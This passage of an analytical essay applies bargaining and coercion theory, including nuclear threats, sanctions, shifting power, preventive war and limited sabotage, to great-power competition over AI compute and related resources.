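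Shows of force were more strongly associated with success. Half of the threats that came with troop movements or similar displays worked, compared with one in eight of the others. But *The Cost-Capitulation Paradox*, a study of American presidents' threats since 1970 based on more than 124,000 archival documents, disputes that costlier signals simply work better.

### The dispute over nuclear blackmail

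*Standoffs*, a chapter of Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann's 2017 book on nuclear coercion, uses the same data to test whether nuclear weapons make threats more effective. It counts a threat as successful only if the target meets every demand and the challenger uses no force, which lowers the overall success rate to about 30%. Challengers with nuclear weapons succeeded 20% of the time, compared with 32% for those without. After adjusting for conventional strength, the stakes and other influences, the estimated rates were 29% and 41%. That gap could be due to chance, so the data don't establish that nuclear weapons make threats less likely to succeed, but they also give no sign that the weapons help.

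Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that nuclear weapons are poorly suited to getting most of what challengers want. The weapons can't capture a city intact or rescue a hostage, and the issue is rarely important enough to the challenger to justify using them. American nuclear superiority did not persuade North Korea to release the captured ship *Pueblo* in 1968. Nuclear-armed challengers were hardly more likely than others to stage a show of force (78% against 74%), which fits poorly with the theory that they win by taking greater risks.

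Kroenig (2013) reaches the opposite conclusion about nuclear superiority, meaning a larger arsenal than the rival's. A superior state expects to suffer less in a nuclear war, which raises its critical risk, as a missile defence would. The effect is small if even the weaker arsenal could destroy most of a country. If prevailing is worth 1 and conceding 0.4, reducing the harm from war from 100 to 80 raises the critical risk only from about 0.6% to 0.7%.

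Kroenig's evidence comes from a widely used dataset of international crises. A follow-up post, *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority for Crisis Bargaining, Part IV* (2013), reports that superior states achieved their basic goals in 53% of nuclear crises and inferior states in 15%. The two studies differ in almost every choice that affects the result.

| | *Standoffs* | Kroenig |
|---|---|---|
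| Cases | 242 pairs of challenger and target, with or without nuclear weapons | 20 crises between nuclear-armed states |
| Success | Target meets every demand and challenger uses no force | State achieves its basic goals |
| Comparison | Challengers with and without nuclear weapons | States with larger and smaller arsenals |
| Result | 20% against 32% | 53% against 15% |

Kroenig's dataset includes crises in which nobody made a demand. In 1964 American aircraft carried Belgian paratroopers to rescue hostages in the Congo, and the Soviet Union denounced the operation. The dataset records this as a US victory and a Soviet defeat, although Washington had not threatened Moscow and Moscow had conceded nothing. *Standoffs* reports that about 85% of the observations in the dataset contain no coercive threat.

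Kroenig replies that the line between compellence and deterrence is too blurred to justify throwing cases out. The Cuban missile crisis, for example, was compellence if the status quo was the moment after the missiles arrived, and deterrence if it was the moment before. He also thinks a dataset in which weak states appear to be better at coercion must be flawed. One possible explanation for that result is that nuclear powers take on harder disputes, but Sechser and Fuhrmann found that only 51% of nuclear challengers' demands concerned territory or leadership, compared with 72% of other challengers' demands.

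Higgins and colleagues, in *Survivability Not Superiority*, reanalysed Kroenig's data and found that the advantage disappeared under reasonable changes to the coding and the statistical model. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, take a middle position. They put the success rate of nuclear compellence at 30% and expect a large nuclear advantage to help mainly when the two sides had not already considered it in deciding whether to enter the crisis. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* suggests that such conflicting results are unsurprising, because different crises work in different ways.

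The evidence that nuclear weapons give no general advantage in coercion is stronger than the evidence about threats between nuclear-armed rivals. The lists in *Standoffs* include only seven threats by one nuclear-armed state against another. Three succeeded: the Soviet threat to Britain over Suez in 1956, and American threats to the Soviet Union over missiles in Cuba in 1962 and a submarine base there in 1970. The other four failed, although in one case China agreed to border talks with the Soviet Union in 1969 after some fighting. The Suez success is doubtful evidence for nuclear coercion, because President Eisenhower was also pressing Britain to withdraw.

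### Economic pressure

*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) examines 174 cases of sanctions. The main dispute over its method concerns the 1990 edition, which counted 40 successes in 115 cases, or 34%, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *The Sanctions Dud*. Hufbauer and his colleagues scored each case from 1 to 4 on how far the sender got what it wanted and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed, then multiplied the two scores. A product of 9 or more counted as success, so a partly successful policy to which sanctions made a real contribution could qualify with 3 × 3.

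The political scientist Robert Pape reviewed the same cases and accepted only five successes, a rate of 4.3% according to the course notes *Sanctions Effectiveness*. Of the other 35 claimed successes, he attributed 18 to military force, found no evidence of the demanded concession in eight, classed six as trade disputes and called three indeterminate. Kimberly Ann Elliott, one of Hufbauer's co-authors, debated the recoding with Pape in *International Security*, which published his reply, *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*.

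Much of the disagreement is about what sanctions are supposed to do. Pape counts a case that ended in military action as a failure because he asks whether sanctions can replace force, while Hufbauer's group can count it as a partial success if sanctions contributed to the result. Hufbauer concedes in an essay for Cato Unbound that success depends on who is judging it. Pape's standard is more useful to a government choosing between sanctions and war, but he leaves out disputes over commercial terms, which have been part of US-Chinese dealings over chips and minerals since 2022. An export control meant to slow a rival's progress can also succeed without producing any concession.

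Both counts concentrate on sanctions that governments imposed, which excludes threats that worked before the sender had to act. Suppose that 100 states are threatened with sanctions and 40 give in at once. The senders then impose sanctions on the other 60, and 12 of those give in. Counting only imposed sanctions would give a success rate of 20%, although 52 of the 100 threats had worked. A later dataset, Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions, addresses this by recording threats separately from the measures that followed. Research has also found that the factors linked to success differ between the threat stage and the imposition stage.

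That correction makes economic coercion look more useful, but imposed sanctions can also provoke war. Japan responded to the American oil embargo of 1941 by going to war.

### Taking without asking

A state can also take what it wants and leave its rival to decide whether to fight, which strategists call a fait accompli. Altman (2017), in *By fait accompli, not coercion*, counted 112 such seizures of territory between 1918 and 2016, compared with 13 cases in which a public threat persuaded a state to give up territory. In 2014, for example, Russia occupied Crimea rather than demanding it under threat of attack, and gambled that Ukraine would not start a war to get it back.

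These figures are counts of gains, so they don't show whether a typical land grab is more likely to succeed than a typical threat. They also leave out territory that changed hands after private threats. Even so, the difference is large enough to challenge theories in which states make demands first and act only after a refusal. A state that takes territory by fait accompli doesn't have to make a threat believable, because its rival must make the next move.

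Seizing territory can also start the war that the taker hoped to avoid. Altman's later book, *Taking Territory*, covers 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024. According to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), the book finds that states now usually seize small areas and then try to avoid war, but that miscalculated seizures have caused many of the wars since 1945. The Soviet Union tried something similar in Cuba, hoping to finish its missile sites before the United States discovered them, but the Americans found them first and responded with a compellent threat.

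Like a seizure of land, a sudden ban on exports of chips or minerals changes the situation before the rival can bargain over it. But a government has to keep a ban in force while the target looks for other suppliers, whereas it holds seized land unless somebody takes it back.

### Threats that leave no record

The surviving record is a biased sample of all coercion. More than 90% of Sechser's cases appear in public news sources from the time, so the dataset probably misses many demands that ambassadors made privately and targets quietly granted. Deterrence is even harder to observe, because it is difficult to know what a would-be attacker intended. Lebow and Stein (1990) criticised two prominent studies for not dealing adequately with this problem.

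Even the type of threat can be disputed. Washington said it threatened China in the 1950s to deter an attack on Taiwan. Lebow and Stein argued that Beijing could see the same threats as compellence, because they forced it to accept the division of its country.

An effective deterrent can look ineffective in the statistics. Fearon showed that signs of a defender's strong interest in protecting another state, such as an alliance, can be associated with failed deterrence in a crisis. The alliance has already deterred the cautious challengers, so those that still start a crisis are unusually determined.

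| | Firm alliance | No alliance |
|---|---|---|
| States that start a crisis | 10 | 50 |
| States that back down after a warning | 3 | 30 |
| States that attack | 7 | 20 |
| Recorded success rate of warnings | 30% | 60% |

The alliance prevents 13 attacks, yet the recorded success rate is only half as high. To see the benefit, a researcher would need to know about the challengers that never started a crisis. Datasets of public threats would likewise omit a case in which Beijing dropped a planned AI control because it expected American retaliation.

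### When the target is another great power

Only 20 of the 242 pairs in Sechser's dataset are between major powers, and nearly half are between a major power and a minor one, so the overall success rate of 41.4% is a poor guide to threats between the United States and China. The figures on nuclear monopoly concern targets that couldn't retaliate with nuclear weapons, and many sanctions cases involve a large economy and a much smaller one. Danilovic's 50% for deterrence among great powers is more relevant, as are Kroenig's crises and the seven threats between nuclear-armed states, but this evidence is sparse or disputed. Altman's finding may apply better to these two countries, because a fait accompli depends more on the rival's reluctance to fight than on superior strength.

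With so few comparable cases, the conditions for success are more useful than an average success rate. The political scientist Alexander George compared individual crises in *The Limits of Coercive Diplomacy* (1994 edition, edited with William Simons). He used "coercive diplomacy" to mean persuading an opponent to stop or undo something it had already begun. He thought success depended above all on the target believing that the coercer cared more about the issue, that compliance was urgent, and that refusal would lead to an unacceptable escalation. He also stressed clear terms of settlement and thought it often helped to offer the target something in return.

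Great powers will find some of these conditions hard to meet over AI. Washington and Beijing both regard leadership in the technology as vital, so neither can easily convince the other that it cares more. One of them might still care much more about a particular licence or shipment. But caring more isn't always enough. *Standoffs* notes that American threats failed to free the embassy hostages in Tehran, even though Iran would have lost little materially by releasing them.

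Urgency is also hard to create. George held that an ultimatum needs a time limit, but Sechser found that compellent threats rarely include an explicit deadline, because leaders want to keep their options open. A target with large stockpiles can wait out economic pressure while it builds substitutes. When the target can retaliate, both sides fear escalation, so a great power usually has to keep its demand small enough that the rival would rather concede than test how far both will go.

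Narrow demands also have the advantage of clear terms. If one government tells another to resume shipments of a mineral, both can check customs records to see when the demand has been met. A demand to stop seeking dominance in AI has no clear endpoint, so the target couldn't be sure that complying would ever end the pressure.

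## What if the disputed resource makes its holder stronger?

Even a narrow, clear demand is hard to grant if granting it makes the rival stronger. A state that gives up a fishing ground loses some fish but is about as likely to win a war as before. When Czechoslovakia gave up the Sudetenland in 1938, it lost the fortified mountains that protected it, and Hitler occupied Prague less than six months later. Advanced chips may be more like the Sudetenland than the fishing ground, since a state can use them to design weapons, break into networks or build still better AI. If so, a government might fight rather than make even a small concession.

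### Concessions that change the next bargain

Fearon's (1996) *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* models two states that repeatedly divide the same territory. In each period, state A announces a division, and state B either accepts it or starts a war in which one eliminates the other. A's chance of winning depends on the share it held in the previous period, so whatever B concedes in one period weakens it in the next. Both states know everything about each other, which rules out war by misjudgement.

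A division is stable if A can't safely demand more and doesn't have to give anything back. For states that judge a gamble by its average result (economists call them risk-neutral), the condition is

*p*(*x*) = *x* − *c*(1 − *δ*).

Here *x* is A's share of the prize, from 0 to 1, and *p*(*x*) is A's chance of winning a war when it holds that share. War causes B a one-time loss of *c*, on a scale where controlling the whole prize for one period is worth 1. The discount factor *δ* is the value today of a benefit worth 1 next period. Multiplying *c* by 1 − *δ* converts the one-time loss into an equivalent constant loss per period.

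At a stable division, B does exactly as well by keeping 1 − *x* forever as by fighting, which is worth 1 − *p*(*x*) − *c*(1 − *δ*) per period. If *p*(*x*) is higher than the condition requires, B's prospects in a war are poor and A can demand more. If *p*(*x*) is lower, B would rather fight than accept the division, so A has to give back some of its share.

The outcome depends on how steeply A's chance of winning rises with its share of the resource. Let *δ* be 0.9 and *c* be 1, so that *c*(1 − *δ*) is 0.1. If *p* = 0.5 + 4(*x* − 0.5)³, A's chance of winning barely changes near an even division, and is only 50.4% when A holds 60% of the resource. The same share gives A a 77% chance under the steeper function *p* = *x*³/(*x*³ + (1 − *x*)³).

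| A's share at the start | A's final share, flat odds | A's final share, steep odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.46 | 0.60 | 1 |
| 0.70 | 0.60 | 1 |

With flat odds, A's share settles near 0.60 from almost any starting point. If A starts with 0.30, its share rises to about 0.37, 0.50, 0.58 and 0.59 over the next four periods and then barely changes. A ends with more than half because it makes all the demands. B gives up everything only if A starts with more than about 0.94, because B would then almost certainly lose a war.

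When the odds of winning rise steeply with a state's share of the resource, there is a tipping point near a share of 0.45. If A starts above it, each gain strengthens A and leads to another until B has nothing left. If A starts below it, A has to make one concession after another until it holds about a tenth, which is too little for B to fight over. Starting shares of 0.44 and 0.46 therefore lead to opposite extremes, even though they make A almost equally strong at first. Fearon calls the flat case defence dominance and the steep case offence dominance, and he shows that the contrast doesn't depend on which side makes the demands.

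Neither case leads to war. A can always find a demand small enough that B would rather accept it than fight, and A would also lose something by fighting. This requires *p* to be continuous, meaning that a small change in the division changes the odds only slightly.

B resists more strongly when the prize affects its future strength, but A still keeps taking slices until B has nothing left. If the prize had no effect on power, B would concede an extra 0.1 at once. If A's chance of winning equals its share, B concedes only 0.01 per period, so A needs ten periods to gain the same amount.

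Two great powers could therefore avoid open war without reaching a lasting settlement. If gaining more of the resource sharply improves a country's odds of winning a war, threats and concessions continue peacefully until one side can no longer bargain. A coercive bargaining equilibrium requires that such gains change the odds fairly little. Second-strike forces help to meet this condition because extra compute doesn't protect a country's cities from retaliation.

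### When power shifts too quickly

Gradual concessions can fail if one small concession sharply raises the recipient's odds of winning a war. For example, two states might have capitals on opposite sides of a river that is easy to defend. Once one state's army has a foothold on the far bank, it can take the rest quickly. That state might want to promise to stop at the foothold, but it would have a strong incentive to break the promise, so the other state may fight before giving up any of its bank. Fearon gives the Golan Heights as a real example of such territory.

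In his model, even a small jump can cause war if the states care enough about the future. Powell found in 2006 that this result depends on which side makes the offers. If the state that has to concede makes them, it keeps whatever both sides save by avoiding war. When war would destroy 20% of the prize, that state then prefers to fight only if the odds jump by at least 25 percentage points.

Powell also traced several kinds of war to a common cause, a shift in power. Power may shift because a rival's economy is growing, because a concession hands over a fortress, or because a state that delays loses the advantage of striking first. If the shift within one period is larger than what both sides save by not fighting, one of them will prefer war now. This is again the commitment problem, because today's benefits may not be enough to satisfy the declining state, and it can't rely on promises of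 generous benefits later.

Suppose a declining state has a 60% chance of winning a war today. The disputed benefits are worth 1 a year and *δ* is 0.9, so this year and all future years are worth 10 in total. If war destroys 20% of this, attacking now is worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 = 4.8. By waiting, the state gets at most all of this year's benefit, and from next year only what a war would then be worth to it. If its odds are about to fall to 55%, waiting is worth 1 + 0.9 × 0.55 × 0.8 × 10, or about 5.0, so it waits. If they are about to fall to 50%, waiting is worth 4.6, so it attacks.

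In general, the state attacks if its odds will fall by more than

(1 − *δ*)[1 − *w*(1 − *d*)] / [*δ*(1 − *d*)],

where *w* is its present chance of winning and *d* is the fraction that war destroys. This assumes that the rising state sets the terms, as in Powell, in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*. In his 2006 version the declining state makes the offers, so it has less to fear from growing weaker.

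| Share destroyed by war | Value of attacking now | Fall that triggers an attack if the rising state sets the terms | The same if the declining state sets the terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.8 | about 7 points | about 32 points |
| 60% | 2.4 | about 21 points | no possible fall |
| 90% | 0.6 | no possible fall | no possible fall |

Preventive war is war begun now because the attacker expects to be weaker later. If war would destroy 90% of the benefits, attacking is worth less than this year's benefit alone, so even a state that expected to lose all its strength next year would wait. Between nuclear powers, preventive war makes sense only if the attacker expects to escape most of the retaliation.

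Whether a shift in power leads to war depends on its speed as well as its size. With 20% destruction, a 20-point fall in one year leads to war, but the same fall spread evenly over four years does not. To keep the peace during those four years, the rising state has to give its rival 84% of the benefits in the first year and still 72% in the fourth, whereas 32% is enough once the shift is over. A government pulling ahead in AI would therefore have to make its largest concessions just when its citizens could see that it was winning.

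Powell doubts that sudden shifts of this size are common. A state that expects to fall behind can make up part of the loss by spending more on its armed forces. The best statistical support for his mechanism comes from American state politics, where parties that expected to lose control made their policies harder to reverse. He thinks this evidence has limited relevance where institutions are weak. In world politics, a third state could cause a sudden shift by changing sides. The Netherlands, for example, could alter the balance in chipmaking by changing its rules on machine exports.

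A state might also start a war because peace has become too expensive. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower told Dulles that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might force the United States to consider starting a war. If both sides are very patient, at least one prefers war when war would destroy a smaller share of their combined resources than they spend on arms. If a war would destroy 20%, their joint military spending would have to exceed about 20% of their combined economies before either side preferred war for this reason. American and Chinese military budgets are far below that.

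### Do chips, power stations and robots shift power suddenly?

The contested resources add to a state's strength in different ways.

| Resource | How a state adds to it | How long it lasts | What could cause a jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Shipments of chips | Years, with newer chips steadily overtaking it | A ban on sales, or software that gets much more from each chip |
| Electricity | Power stations and grid lines that take years to build | Decades | A new supply that lets idle chips start running |
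| Robot production | Factories, perhaps staffed partly by robots | Years | Robots that build more robots |

Electricity fits the gradual pattern best. A large power station is hard to hide and slow to build, so a rival has time to respond. Robot production would be more unsettling if robots did most of the work of making new ones. If two rivals had equal numbers of robots and one doubled its stock in a year while the other's stayed the same, the first country's share of their combined total would rise from half to two-thirds. But robots need motors, magnets and electricity, and a shortage of any of these would slow the doubling.

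Chips lose value over time, unlike the territory Fearon discusses. A state's advantage from a large shipment won as a concession fades unless more shipments follow. Selling chips to a rival is therefore less dangerous than giving it land, and the seller keeps some leverage. But a ban makes the target decline faster.

For example, suppose two states start with equal compute and chips lose a quarter of their usefulness every year. One state replaces what it loses, while a ban stops the other from buying any chips. The second state's share of compute falls from 50% to 43% in the first year and to 30% after three. Its chance of winning a war depends on much besides compute, but in the extreme case where its odds equalled its share, they would fall by 7 points in the first year. If war destroys 20% of the benefits, a state with even odds attacks only if it expects those odds to fall by more than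 about 8 points, so this state would wait. But the state imposing the ban would have to hand over about 91% of that year's benefits as compensation, which few governments would do while trying to hold a rival back.

If the odds of winning depend steeply on compute, as assumed earlier, the same loss of chips would cut the target's chance of winning from 50% to 30%. The target would attack if war destroyed 20% of the benefits, but not if it destroyed 60%. The danger of a chip ban therefore depends less on how many chips the target loses than on how much military strength a small lead in compute provides.

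### Is AI speeding up its own progress?

Software is the most likely source of a sudden shift, because a better training method can make every chip a state already owns more useful. AI systems that improve AI research could also produce such methods faster and faster. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts. More than half saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

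AI already does a good deal of the work in AI research. Until June 2026, AI agents at OpenAI ran for fewer total hours than its research staff worked. By mid-August they were doing 3.1 workdays for every human workday, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The company says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

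Research progress grows more slowly than the hours that AI agents work. People still choose the research priorities, and among tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, over half of the agents' successes needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the main bottlenecks, with compute as another limit. If AI made 80% of research work ten times faster and left the rest unchanged, research overall would go about 3.6 times faster, and only five times faster if that 80% took no time at all.

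AI research is therefore getting faster, but this doesn't yet show that one country is about to pull far ahead of another. Chinese and American laboratories can both use AI agents, so the balance of power shifts only if one side gains more from them. A lead might also be brief. Rendall and colleagues note the argument that spies could steal the advances behind it.

A lead in AI also has to become military strength before it changes the odds in a war. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, expects AGI to give its developer military advantages. But Rendall and colleagues also report the sceptics' reply, which Fearon shares, that even brilliant ideas must still go through procurement and production. In Powell's model, such delays help keep the peace by splitting one large shift in power into many smaller ones.

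Some military uses of AI need much less time. A state can use a better hacking system as soon as it works, and it can send new software to drones it already owns. Cyber operations and drone warfare could therefore change within months, while fleets, missile forces and factories change over years. The resulting shift in power might be large enough to decide a limited war but too small to make a nuclear war worth starting.

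A false belief that a rival is about to pull far ahead could be enough to start a preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) attribute an all-out race for AGI to the expectation that the first state to achieve it will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage.

Rendall and colleagues still see reasons to doubt that a state would attack. Leaders with no experience of superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine them attacking a nuclear-armed country over apparently harmless research. They might also be unable to destroy the rival's programme, although limited sabotage could perhaps slow it. But Rendall and colleagues also point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962. They think a similar gamble would be especially likely if the rival's leading systems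 were visibly and rapidly improving themselves. That evidence might come too late for a gradual settlement.

### Bargaining over power itself

States can bargain to limit a dangerous shift in power. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why a rising state wouldn't give up some of its future strength to reassure its rival. He adds this option to a two-period version of the commitment problem, so that the states divide both the disputed territory and the military resources that determine who would win a war. In this model, war never happens, however large or fast the original shift would have been, because a rising state that has given up the extra ships or missiles can't use them later to reopen the deal.

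His main example is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The United States had set out to build a navy "second to none", and Britain, which then had the largest, could not have kept up for long. The treaty limited the fleets of five powers. The United States destroyed 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones to meet its terms. The agreement eased the rivalry between the United States and Britain, but Japan announced in 1934 that it would leave.

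The European Coal and Steel Community of 1951 put the French and West German coal and steel industries under a common authority. Both countries could keep growing, and each would have had early warning if the other started to rearm. American troops in West Germany and a shared fear of the Soviet Union also helped to keep the peace.

Compute looks promising for a similar bargain because chips are physical objects that governments can count and sell in agreed numbers. Talent and algorithms are harder to hand over, but Chadefaux answers that these add to power mainly in combination with material resources. He suggests that power might take the form *M*^*α* × *I*^(1−*α*), where *M* is material resources, *I* is immaterial ones such as knowledge, and *α* is the weight of the material part. If *α* is one half and a state's algorithms become twice as good, halving its chips would leave its power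 unchanged.

A bargain of this kind faces several obstacles even if neither side hides anything. Some capabilities come in jumps, as with a state's first nuclear weapon, so there may be no concession of exactly the right size. Economic growth and military power often come from the same source, and Chadefaux notes that China might refuse to slow its economy just to reassure its neighbours. Compute has this problem too, since the same data centre can serve hospitals, banks and weapons laboratories.

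Compute can move easily between uses. In August 2026, after OpenAI restricted work on its powerful Astra model for security reasons, the compute it assigned to such models fell by 59% in a week. Increases for other models offset about 85% of that decline. A treaty that limited one kind of AI project could likewise free chips for another, so a limit on total compute would constrain a state's power more reliably.

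Other countries complicate the bargain, because if China limited its compute to satisfy the United States, it would also become weaker relative to India and Japan. Leaders who make concessions may also face danger at home. A would-be assassin shot the Japanese prime minister Hamaguchi Osachi in 1930, after his government had accepted new naval limits. Chadefaux found that Fearon's peaceful result can also fail if the rising state cares less about the future than the declining one, because it is then unwilling to give up much now for later gains.

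Hidden progress is a more basic problem, because Chadefaux's proof assumes that each side knows everything relevant about the other. In the example above, halving the chips keeps power constant only if both governments know that the algorithms have become twice as good. A laboratory could keep such an advance secret, and Rendall and colleagues observe that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles. Even after settling on an exact number of chips, two governments could therefore disagree about which of them was getting stronger.

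Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, examine a state deciding whether to make a military investment that would shift the balance of power. If its rival can see the investment, the threat of preventive war deters the state from making it, and there is no war. If the investment can stay hidden, the state may be tempted to finish it in secret and present the new balance as a fait accompli. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence of the investment.

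With Powell's numbers, even weak evidence could lead to war. The declining state again has a 60% chance of winning a war that would destroy 20% of the benefits. It suspects a secret AI project that would cut its odds by 30 points next year, but thinks there is only a 30% chance that the project exists. The expected fall is 9 points, which is more than the 7 that trigger an attack, so the state would go to war over a project that it thought probably didn't exist. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 partly over weapons programmes that it never found.

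A state with no secret project would benefit from proving it, but it might have to open its laboratories to the rival it most wants to keep out. If war would destroy 60% of the benefits, an attack would be justified only if the expected fall exceeded 21 points, so the same suspicion wouldn't be enough. The threat of nuclear retaliation can therefore deter an attack despite some uncertainty about a rival's progress, as long as each side still believes its own weapons would survive.

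## Can limited sabotage replace preventive war?

A state that fears a rival's rise can slow it through limited hostile action short of full war, such as bombing a reactor or damaging machinery with a computer virus. Schram (2021) calls this hassling. Many scholars and officials think such operations are dangerous because a mistake could escalate. In *Hassling*, Schram argues that they can also prevent a larger war.

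In Schram's account, a rising state invests in something that will make it stronger later, such as a nuclear programme. Its rival can accept the investment, degrade it (which Schram calls "hassling"), or go to war before it matures. If there is no war, the two states divide the disputed benefits according to how each would do in a later war. Hassling takes resources, but it reduces the coming shift in power. If the shift becomes small enough, the rising state can again offer terms that its rival prefers to fighting.

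### When sabotage is better than war

In the earlier example of shifting power, a declining state has a 60% chance of winning a war that would destroy 20% of benefits worth 10 in total, so attacking now is worth 4.80. If that chance is about to fall by 15 points, accepting the fall is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 0.45 × 0.8 × 10 = 4.24, so the state attacks. Suppose instead that sabotage reduces its benefits by 0.05 and limits the fall to 6 points. Sabotage is then worth 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.54 × 0.8 × 10, or about 4.84, so the state chooses it over war.

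The rising state is also better off with sabotage, which leaves it with about 5.1, minus the damage, compared with 3.2 after a war. But the saboteur only slightly prefers sabotage to war. If sabotage cut the fall only to 7 points, it would be worth 4.77 to the saboteur, which would then go to war.

The effect also has to last. Suppose the sabotage postpones the other 9 points by a year. The declining state, now with a 54% chance of winning, would then value war at 4.32 and acceptance at no more than 4.24, so the sabotage would only delay its attack by a year. A second round of sabotage could prevent the attack by splitting the remaining fall into steps of 6 and 3 points. Hassling can therefore keep the peace by turning one large shift into several smaller ones, but the saboteur may have to repeat it.

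Sabotage replaces war only if the state would otherwise have fought. The next table repeats the calculation for more destructive wars, assuming that the declining state receives all of this year's benefits unless it fights.

| Share destroyed by war | War now | Accept a 15-point fall | Sabotage that cuts the fall to 6 points | What sabotage replaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.80 | 4.24 | 4.84 | War |
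| 60% | 2.40 | 2.62 | 2.89 | Acceptance |
| 90% | 0.60 | 1.41 | 1.44 | Acceptance |

If war would destroy 90% of the benefits, as a nuclear war might, the declining state would have kept the peace even without sabotage. Sabotage gains it only 0.03, and if sabotage had more than about a 4% chance of starting the war, the state would do better to accept the shift. Between nuclear powers, a means of sabotage that takes few resources may add hostility without preventing any war.

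*Hassling as Money Burning* describes another way low-level conflict could avert a preventive war. Low-level fighting makes victory in a larger war less valuable if it would continue afterward. If it reduced the value of war in the first example from 4.80 to 4.20, the declining state would accept its loss of power, as long as it lost less than 0.04 from the fighting in the meantime.

### How a better ability to sabotage can backfire

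So far the size of the rising state's investment has been fixed. *When Deterrence Fails* (Schram 2020), a follow-up that circulated before the first paper was published, lets the rising state choose how much to invest. The rising state knows part of its rival's ability to hassle from the rival's aircraft and past raids, but another part is private, such as a secret cyberweapon or the rival's willingness to use it. The rising state therefore doesn't know how much it can invest before its rival responds with sabotage or war.

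In the model, an investment of *t* adds *t* to the rising state's chance of winning a later war, and hassling of *h* subtracts *h* from it. Hassling costs the rival *h*²/*F*, where *F* is larger for a rival that is better at it. The rival does best to set *h* at *F*/2, and it goes to war only if

*t* > *k* + *F*/4,

where *k* is the combined cost of war to both sides. Without hassling, this is Powell's condition that the shift must exceed what the two sides save by not fighting. A better ability to hassle raises the largest investment that the rival will tolerate. That helps to prevent war over any given investment, but it also gives the rising state a reason to invest more.

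In one of Schram's examples, *k* is 0.5 and the rising state thinks its rival is 80% likely to be willing to hassle heavily and 20% likely to be reluctant. The rival then improves the public part of its ability.

| | Before the improvement | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Largest investment a reluctant rival tolerates | 0.625 | 0.650 |
| Largest investment a willing rival tolerates | 0.675 | 0.825 |
| What the rising state invests | 0.625 | 0.825 |
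| Chance of war | 0 | 20% |
| Rival's average payoff | 0.44 | 0.40 |

Before the improvement, the rising state has little to gain from investing more than a reluctant rival would tolerate, so it stays at the safe level. Afterwards it has much more to gain, so it invests more and gambles that its rival is willing to hassle. If the rival is reluctant, there is a war. Schram calls this emboldening.

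A better ability to sabotage can also hurt the state that has it by making that state more predictable. In another example, the improvement raises the safe investment from 0.625 to 0.70, and there is no war with or without it. But the willing rival's payoff falls from 0.525 to 0.475, because the rival gains less from letting the rising state think it might face a war. Schram shows that emboldening and predictability are the only ways the improvement can backfire in this model.

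Better sabotage can help avoid preventive war if the improvement is large enough. A state that could destroy every new facility with almost no effort or risk might persuade its rival not to build any. Cyberweapons are unlikely to be that reliable, because a target that detects an attack can repair the flaw that let the attacker in, and the same method may not work again.

### Containment as a test of intentions

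These models assume that the rising state will use its new strength against its rival. *Hedging for Better Bets* (Yoder 2019) is about a declining state that doesn't know whether its goals conflict with the rising state's. Cooperation by the rising state is weak evidence of good intentions, because a hostile state would also cooperate until it was strong enough to stop. Yoder argues that limited containment makes cooperation stronger evidence.

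Suppose a hostile rising state could gain 3 by acting aggressively now, or pretend to be friendly and gain 5 next year. If next year's benefits are worth 90% of today's, pretending is worth 4.5, so the state pretends. If containment reduces the later gain to 3, pretending is worth only 2.7, so the state acts now and reveals its aims. A state that keeps cooperating is then more likely to be friendly. If its rival initially saw a 50% chance that it was hostile, and one in five hostile states would still pretend, continued cooperation would lower that estimate to about 17%.

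In Yoder's model, this is enough to dissuade the declining state from war even when the shift in power is large. The two states still compete, which leaves both somewhat worse off, even if their goals are compatible. Containment also has to be mild enough that a friendly state still gains by cooperating. Preventive war remains possible if the declining state already knows that the other's goals conflict with its own, as Washington's and Beijing's do over Taiwan.

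*Putting Yourself Out There*, a conference paper by Schram and Yoder, combines the two ideas. A rising state chooses how aggressively to expand, and its rival can respond with anything from inaction to full war. They find that the option of a limited response rules out war and lets a friendly rising state show its intentions by holding back. This result is more hopeful than that of *When Deterrence Fails* because the uncertainty is about the rising state's aims. In *When Deterrence Fails*, those aims were clear and the uncertainty was about the rival's ability and willingness to hassle. Great powers competing over AI face both kinds of uncertainty.

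### What limited attacks have achieved

In June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed an unfinished reactor near Baghdad. Iraq, which was already at war with Iran, did not strike back. The raid removed one route to a bomb but gave Iraq more reason to look for another, and Iraq then expanded a secret effort to make material for nuclear weapons. That effort ended only after the Gulf War of 1991 and the inspections that followed. It is hard to say that the raid replaced a war, because Israel was unlikely to invade a country it did not border.

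Israel's attack on Syria in 2007 is a better example of success. Israel disabled Syrian air defences with a cyberattack and bombed a reactor that Syria was secretly building. Syria did not retaliate or rebuild the reactor. Israel did not admit responsibility for more than ten years, which made it easier for the Syrian government to deny that the reactor had existed and avoid pressure for revenge. Schram still classes the episode as a failure of deterrence, since Israel would have preferred Syria not to build the reactor. The Syrian civil war, which began in 2011, makes it impossible to know whether Syria would otherwise have resumed the programme.

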